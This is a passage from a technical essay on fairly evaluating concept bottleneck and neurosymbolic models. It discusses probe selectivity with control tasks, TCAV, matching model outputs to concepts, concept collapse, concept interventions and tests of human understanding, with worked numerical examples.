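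The work to account for includes more than the rule itself. In late 2023, Cunnington and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write the code that turns BLIP's predictions into examples for the symbolic learner. Accuracy on digit addition fell from 84.9% to 51.6%, and simple manual corrections restored it. On the plant task, the errors were too serious to fix easily. Newer language models would probably need less help, but someone still has to check the code.

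A paper should state how many hours people spent on the rules, the set of possible rules and the connecting code, and what expertise they needed. It should also state how often they revised the rules after seeing validation results, because each revision is tuning that the black box did not receive.

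## Measuring concept quality in the same way for every model

Two models can have the same images, labels and tuning budget and still have concept scores that are not comparable. A CBM has an output for each concept, so researchers can check that output against the true label. A black-box network has no such outputs, so researchers have to train a second, smaller model, called a probe, to predict the concepts from the network's internal activity. The probe's own errors lower the score, but a powerful probe can also raise it by computing concepts that the network never computed. The bird experiment of Koh and colleagues, for example, used a probe to measure concept error only for the standard model.

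### How much of the score belongs to the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to check a probe. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

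| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout did not help; at a rate of 0.4, that probe's selectivity was 4.1.

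Image tasks need a different control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that gives the inputs random labels. If every photograph had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new photographs, and every probe would look selective. The random labels therefore have to follow a structure that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes the successive internal states of language models. A state's position alone helps predict the result, so the control task gives all states at one position the same random label.

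In the bird data, all birds of one species have the same attribute labels, so a probe can predict the wing colour just by recognising the species. A suitable control would give each of the 200 species a random set of attributes. If a probe scored 91% on the real attributes and 88% on the random ones, most of its success could come from recognising species.

A high control score can be due to the network rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task and about 94% on the real one. This low selectivity contradicted the paper's other evidence that the probe could learn little by itself. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the network's activity contains no information about random labels. When a network identifies words or species very clearly, a probe can more easily learn any labelling of them, even a random one.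 Researchers should therefore report both accuracies as well as the difference.

Researchers can compare all the models by training the same linear probe on each, including the CBM and the neurosymbolic model. Each probe should use the same layer of the perception network, the same labelled images and the same control task. Researchers should report the probe score beside the direct concept score, because the two can differ completely. The XOR model with swapped bits has a direct concept score of 0%, but a probe would score 100%, because it learns from the labels which output means what.

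### Testing a concept's influence with TCAV

A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that measures whether a concept influences an answer, for example whether stripes matter for the answer "zebra".

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of the paper's examples, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
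2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activity in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the network's zebra score h rises when the activity moves in that direction. This is S = ∇h · v, where ∇h lists the effect of each unit on the score.
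5. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.
6. Repeat with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. If it doesn't, discard the concept.

With two units, ∇h = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8) give S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This counts as positive, and a value of 0.001 would count just as much.

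To test TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image. The captions were reliable for some networks and noisy for others. Removing the captions at test time showed how much each network depended on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched that dependence.

TCAV can miss concepts that matter in reasoning tasks. Suppose a network reads two digits perfectly and decides whether their sum is odd. Making the left digit "more odd" raises the score for "odd" when the right digit is even and lowers it when the right digit is odd. Each case makes up half of the pairs with an odd sum, so the TCAV score for "the left digit is odd" is 0.5, and step 6 would discard the concept even though every answer depends on it. TCAV also doesn't measure how accurately a network recognises a concept, so it can't replace the common probe.

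### Matching outputs to concepts

A model trained only on answers has no reason to use its third output for the digit 3. Suppose a network sorts 300 images of three digits like this:

| True digit | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Matching each digit with the output of the same number gives an accuracy of 0%, because the diagonal is empty. Pairing digit 0 with output 2, digit 1 with output 0 and digit 2 with output 1 gives 100%. Ten digits have more than 3.6 million one-to-one pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the one with the highest total without trying them all.

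*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) instead uses a greedy method, which repeatedly takes the best remaining pair and can miss the best overall pairing. Suppose 60 images of 0 go to output 0 and 40 to output 1, 55 images of 1 go to output 0 and 45 to output 2, and all 100 images of 2 go to output 2. The greedy method pairs 2 with output 2, matching 100 images, then 0 with output 0, matching 60. This leaves 1 with output 1, which matches none, so the total is 160 out of 300. The Hungarian algorithm matches 195 by pairing 0 with output 1 and 1 with output 0.

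Matching also raises the score of a network that has learned nothing. Averaged over all pairings, the accuracy with k outputs is exactly 1/k, so the best pairing scores at least 1/k, or 10% with ten outputs. Researchers should choose the pairing on validation images, score it on different images, and count the labels they used to choose it.

Marconato and colleagues point out that matching works only if the network has separated the true concepts and just shuffled or renamed them. If the network in the example had merged two concepts by sending images of both 1 and 2 to output 0, no one-to-one pairing could score above 67%.

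Matching is inappropriate when the model's outputs already have fixed meanings. In DeepProbLog, for example, the addition rule uses output 4 as the number 4. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, the shortcut that shifts every digit by five has a concept accuracy of 0% before matching and 100% after, so matching would hide the fault that the benchmark was built to expose. The unmatched score is also the right one for a CBM with concept labels, because it was trained to give each output a specific meaning. Matching suits models whose outputs have no assigned meanings, such as a CBM without concept labels.

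Researchers can also use matching to repair a model. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a probe shows that two concepts have swapped meanings, and the user then swaps their labels. This repair uses concept labels, so competing models should get the same number of labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) and *Right for the Right Reasons* both describe another option, which is to set the concept names during training with one labelled image per concept.

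### Why a gap of 82 points can be ambiguous

The small component swap on digit addition described earlier comes from *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, a July 2026 paper by Takemura and Inoue. Its models learned from sums alone and produced these results.

| Part after the digit network | Digit accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Logic program in matrix form | 95.4% | 167.8 s |
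| Linear layer | 13.2% | 21.1 s |
| Layer on all digit pairs | 10.9% | 20.2 s |
| Multilayer perceptron | 9.0% | 20.3 s |
| Self-attention | 8.6% | 22.2 s |

The paper describes no matching step, and the scores show that there was none. Two of the scores are below 10%, which is the lowest score possible when ten outputs are matched on the test images.

As with the GRU in the temporal-logic study, a network that scores low without matching may still distinguish the images. If it separated all ten digits perfectly but numbered them at random, it would get one digit in ten right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. The average of ten such runs would typically fall between about 7% and 13%, as the four baselines do. Accuracy on the sums might have helped distinguish such networks from ones that had learned nothing, but the paper doesn't report it for this experiment.

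The description of the baselines is also incomplete. For instance, the linear baseline is a network with ten outputs followed by a layer with ten outputs, but adding two digits gives 19 possible sums. It is unclear whether the researchers scored the outputs before or after the extra layer.

A network can learn to separate the digits without rules. The CBM that Bortolotti and colleagues trained with an entropy term had no rules or concept labels, and its matched concept F1 on digit addition was 0.99. The 95.4% does show that the logic program attached the right names to the digits. Matching the baselines' saved outputs to the digits with the Hungarian algorithm would take minutes and would show how much of the remaining gap is not due to naming.

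Another experiment in the paper uses only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 for training. Of the 5,139 images of the digits 0 to 4 in the standard MNIST test set, 19.1% are zeros and 41.2% are zeros or ones. LTN scored 19.1%, so it probably classified every image as 0. The matrix method scored 41.1%, as expected from a model that classifies 0 and 1 correctly and takes a shortcut on the other three digits. Matching would raise that score to about 80%, even though the model would still use the same shortcut.

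DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, which a reasoning shortcut can't explain. If one network reads both images, it must read 0 correctly to fit the sum 0 + 0 = 0, and then must read 1 correctly to fit 0 + 1 = 1. Any reading that fits the training sums therefore scores at least 41%. The score stayed at 0.2% even when extra sums left only one valid reading. Either training failed, or the evaluation matched the network's outputs to the wrong digits.

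### Concept collapse

Concept collapse, which Bortolotti and colleagues include in rsbench, measures how much a model mixes distinct concepts. Its simplest form divides the number of outputs the model uses by the number of true concepts and subtracts the result from one. A network that distinguishes only odd digits from even ones uses two outputs for ten digits, so its collapse is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

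Although high collapse indicates a problem, a network can have a collapse of 0 and still get the concepts wrong. The network that shifts every digit by five does, because it uses all ten outputs, and so does a network that guesses at random. The next table shows results from the later study by Bortolotti and colleagues, where the CLEVR task is to sort images of two to four objects into three classes.

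| Task | Model | Collapse | Concept F1 after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit parity | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Digit parity | DeepProbLog | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Digit parity | SENN | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| CLEVR | DeepProbLog | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| CLEVR | CBM | 0.35 | 0.19 |

SENN has almost no collapse, but its concept F1 is only 0.49. On CLEVR, the CBM has less collapse than DeepProbLog but worse concepts. A training method that compares altered copies of the same image reduced collapse on parity but did not improve the concept scores. Collapse is therefore best used to explain a low concept score, and a full confusion matrix is more informative than either measure.

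### Replacing the learned layer with the true rule

A CBM's prediction layer can learn to compensate for bad concepts, which hides them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows this with a component swap. A post-hoc CBM adds concepts to a finished, frozen network. The task's own images usually lack concept labels, so developers train the concepts on other images or on labels from another AI model.

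The researchers used artificial images in which each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, so they knew every true concept. The task was to assign each object to one of 36 classes. They tested each set of concepts with a learned prediction layer and then with the correct rule. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| How the concepts were learned | Concepts | Answers, learned layer | Answers, true rule |
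|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Task images, a quarter of labels wrong at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Images of a different style, true labels | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

All six models look perfect or nearly so with the learned layer, but with the true rule the worst is barely better than guessing, which would give 2.8%. Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out in training, but systematic errors, such as always reporting a boat when there is water, do not.

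The last row also shows how concept accuracy can mislead. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, there must be at least ten concepts, and each image contains only three of them. A model that marked every concept as absent would therefore score at least 70%. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, because that measure gives equal weight to present and absent concepts.

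Grounding DINO finds objects in natural photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure partly to the unfamiliar plain shapes. The 4% figure therefore does not show how well such models do on photographs. The test works for any model with named concepts, provided someone knows the correct rule. It effectively turns a CBM into a neurosymbolic model, so both can take the test on equal terms.

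### Correcting concepts by hand

If concepts mean what their names suggest, replacing a wrong one with its true value should improve the answers. For a neurosymbolic model with a correct and complete rule, correcting every concept gives 100% accuracy by construction, so the informative result is the accuracy after one, two or three corrections. Accuracy can even fall after a correction. For example, the XOR model with swapped bits reads (0,1) as (1,0) and correctly answers 1. If a user corrects only the left bit, the model has (0,0) and wrongly answers 0.

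*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a synthetic benchmark for tests of concept quality. Of the 123 papers on concept models it reviews, 72 used the bird dataset, which has noisy and missing concept labels. The benchmark contains pictures of 7,680 fictional robots of two types, which differ in body features such as foot shape. The researchers wrote the rule that links these features to types, so they could vary one condition at a time.

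A black-box network reached 88% accuracy on this task. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of a CBM, averaged over ten seeds, before and after a simulated expert corrected all the concepts the CBM was uncertain about. The expert is right about 80% of the time on every concept.

| Concept set | No correction | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
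| Concepts an annotator would list | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 |

When the CBM has the right concepts, correcting its concept predictions to their true values raises its accuracy to 4 points above the black box's, though the black box gets no human help. The annotator's list omits four of the ten foot shapes because they did not occur in the training sample. Robots with those feet make up 40% of the test set, and the CBM is right on only 77% of them even when every listed concept is corrected.

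In the last two rows, correcting the concepts lowers accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though no yes-or-no prediction changed, so the models must have relied on extra information leaked through the unrounded values. Every intervention study should include this control because it needs no extra labels.

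The language model was also right on about 80% of concepts, but with the first two concept sets it recovered only 11% of the possible gain, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. Most of its errors were about whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how useful a person's or model's corrections are.

CEM, another design tested, gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single value. A probe trained on robots with the unfamiliar feet recovered their foot shape from these numbers 99% of the time. Probes trained on the familiar feet did so between 30% and 90% of the time. The numbers contained the information, but a model trained on familiar robots could not reliably extract it, so the 99% score alone would have overstated what CEM could do with it.

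The benchmark's second task is to check completed Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block is valid. Each model could leave difficult boards to a person, but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. On sharp images, the CBM handled 79.8% of boards and the black box 2.6%. The concept models also received 27 extra labels per board in training, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of the design alone. On blurred images, the CBM's share fell to 58.8%, although its accuracy on each concept fell by only a few points. If errors on the 27 concepts were independent, 99% accuracy on each would leave about 24% of boards with at least one error, and 97% would leave 56%.

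Corrections can also be permanent. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) ties each concept to example image parts, called prototypes, which a user can inspect, relabel or delete. In models trained on coloured digits with noisy concept labels, deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary CBM has no prototypes to edit, so a fair comparison would spend the same human effort on cleaning the CBM's training labels.

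### Changing the rule at test time

Another way to test what concepts mean is to keep the perception network and ask a new question, though the result depends on the question chosen. The table shows how well a network that shifts every digit by five would do if all 100 digit pairs were equally common.

| Question, answered by a written rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What is the sum, on the MNAdd-EvenOdd training pairs? | 100% |
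| What is the sum, on all pairs? | 50% |
| Is the left digit larger than the right? | 50% |
| Are the two digits the same? | 100% |

The last question is new but can't detect the wrong reading, because equal digits stay equal after the shift. Before running the test, researchers should work out which wrong readings the old rule allows and pick a new rule for which those readings give wrong answers.

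Takemura and Inoue ran a test of this kind by training models on the remainder of a sum and then testing them on the plain sum. With 25,600 training pairs, DeepProbLog classified 89.5% of digits correctly when the remainder was modulo 9, but only 3.1% when it was modulo 10, which permits the shift by five. Accuracy on the plain sums broadly tracked digit accuracy.

Researchers can test a concept-bottleneck model on a changed rule by replacing its prediction layer with the new rule. The closest equivalent for a black box is to freeze every model's perception network and train the same small layer on a few hundred examples of the new question. This second test measures how reusable the features are, and researchers should report it separately from the test with written rules.

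### Evidence about people

None of these scores measures whether people understand a model. Kim and colleagues tested such understanding by showing 50 online workers saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer, for the networks trained on captioned pictures. The workers then rated how much each network relied on the picture and on the caption. Workers correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment didn't test whether people understand TCAV scores any better.

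The newer studies also leave open whether concepts help people understand a model. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated their experts, and real people may make concentrated errors like the language model's. Colamonaco and colleagues ask whether people can verify concepts by looking at prototypes, but answer with example rows in which the concept is easy to recognise. A direct test would show one group of participants a model's concepts and another group only its past answers, then ask both to predict its answers on new images or spot its mistakes. Both groups would have equal time and see the same images. If they did equally well, the concepts would not have helped people understand the model, even if the concepts were accurate.
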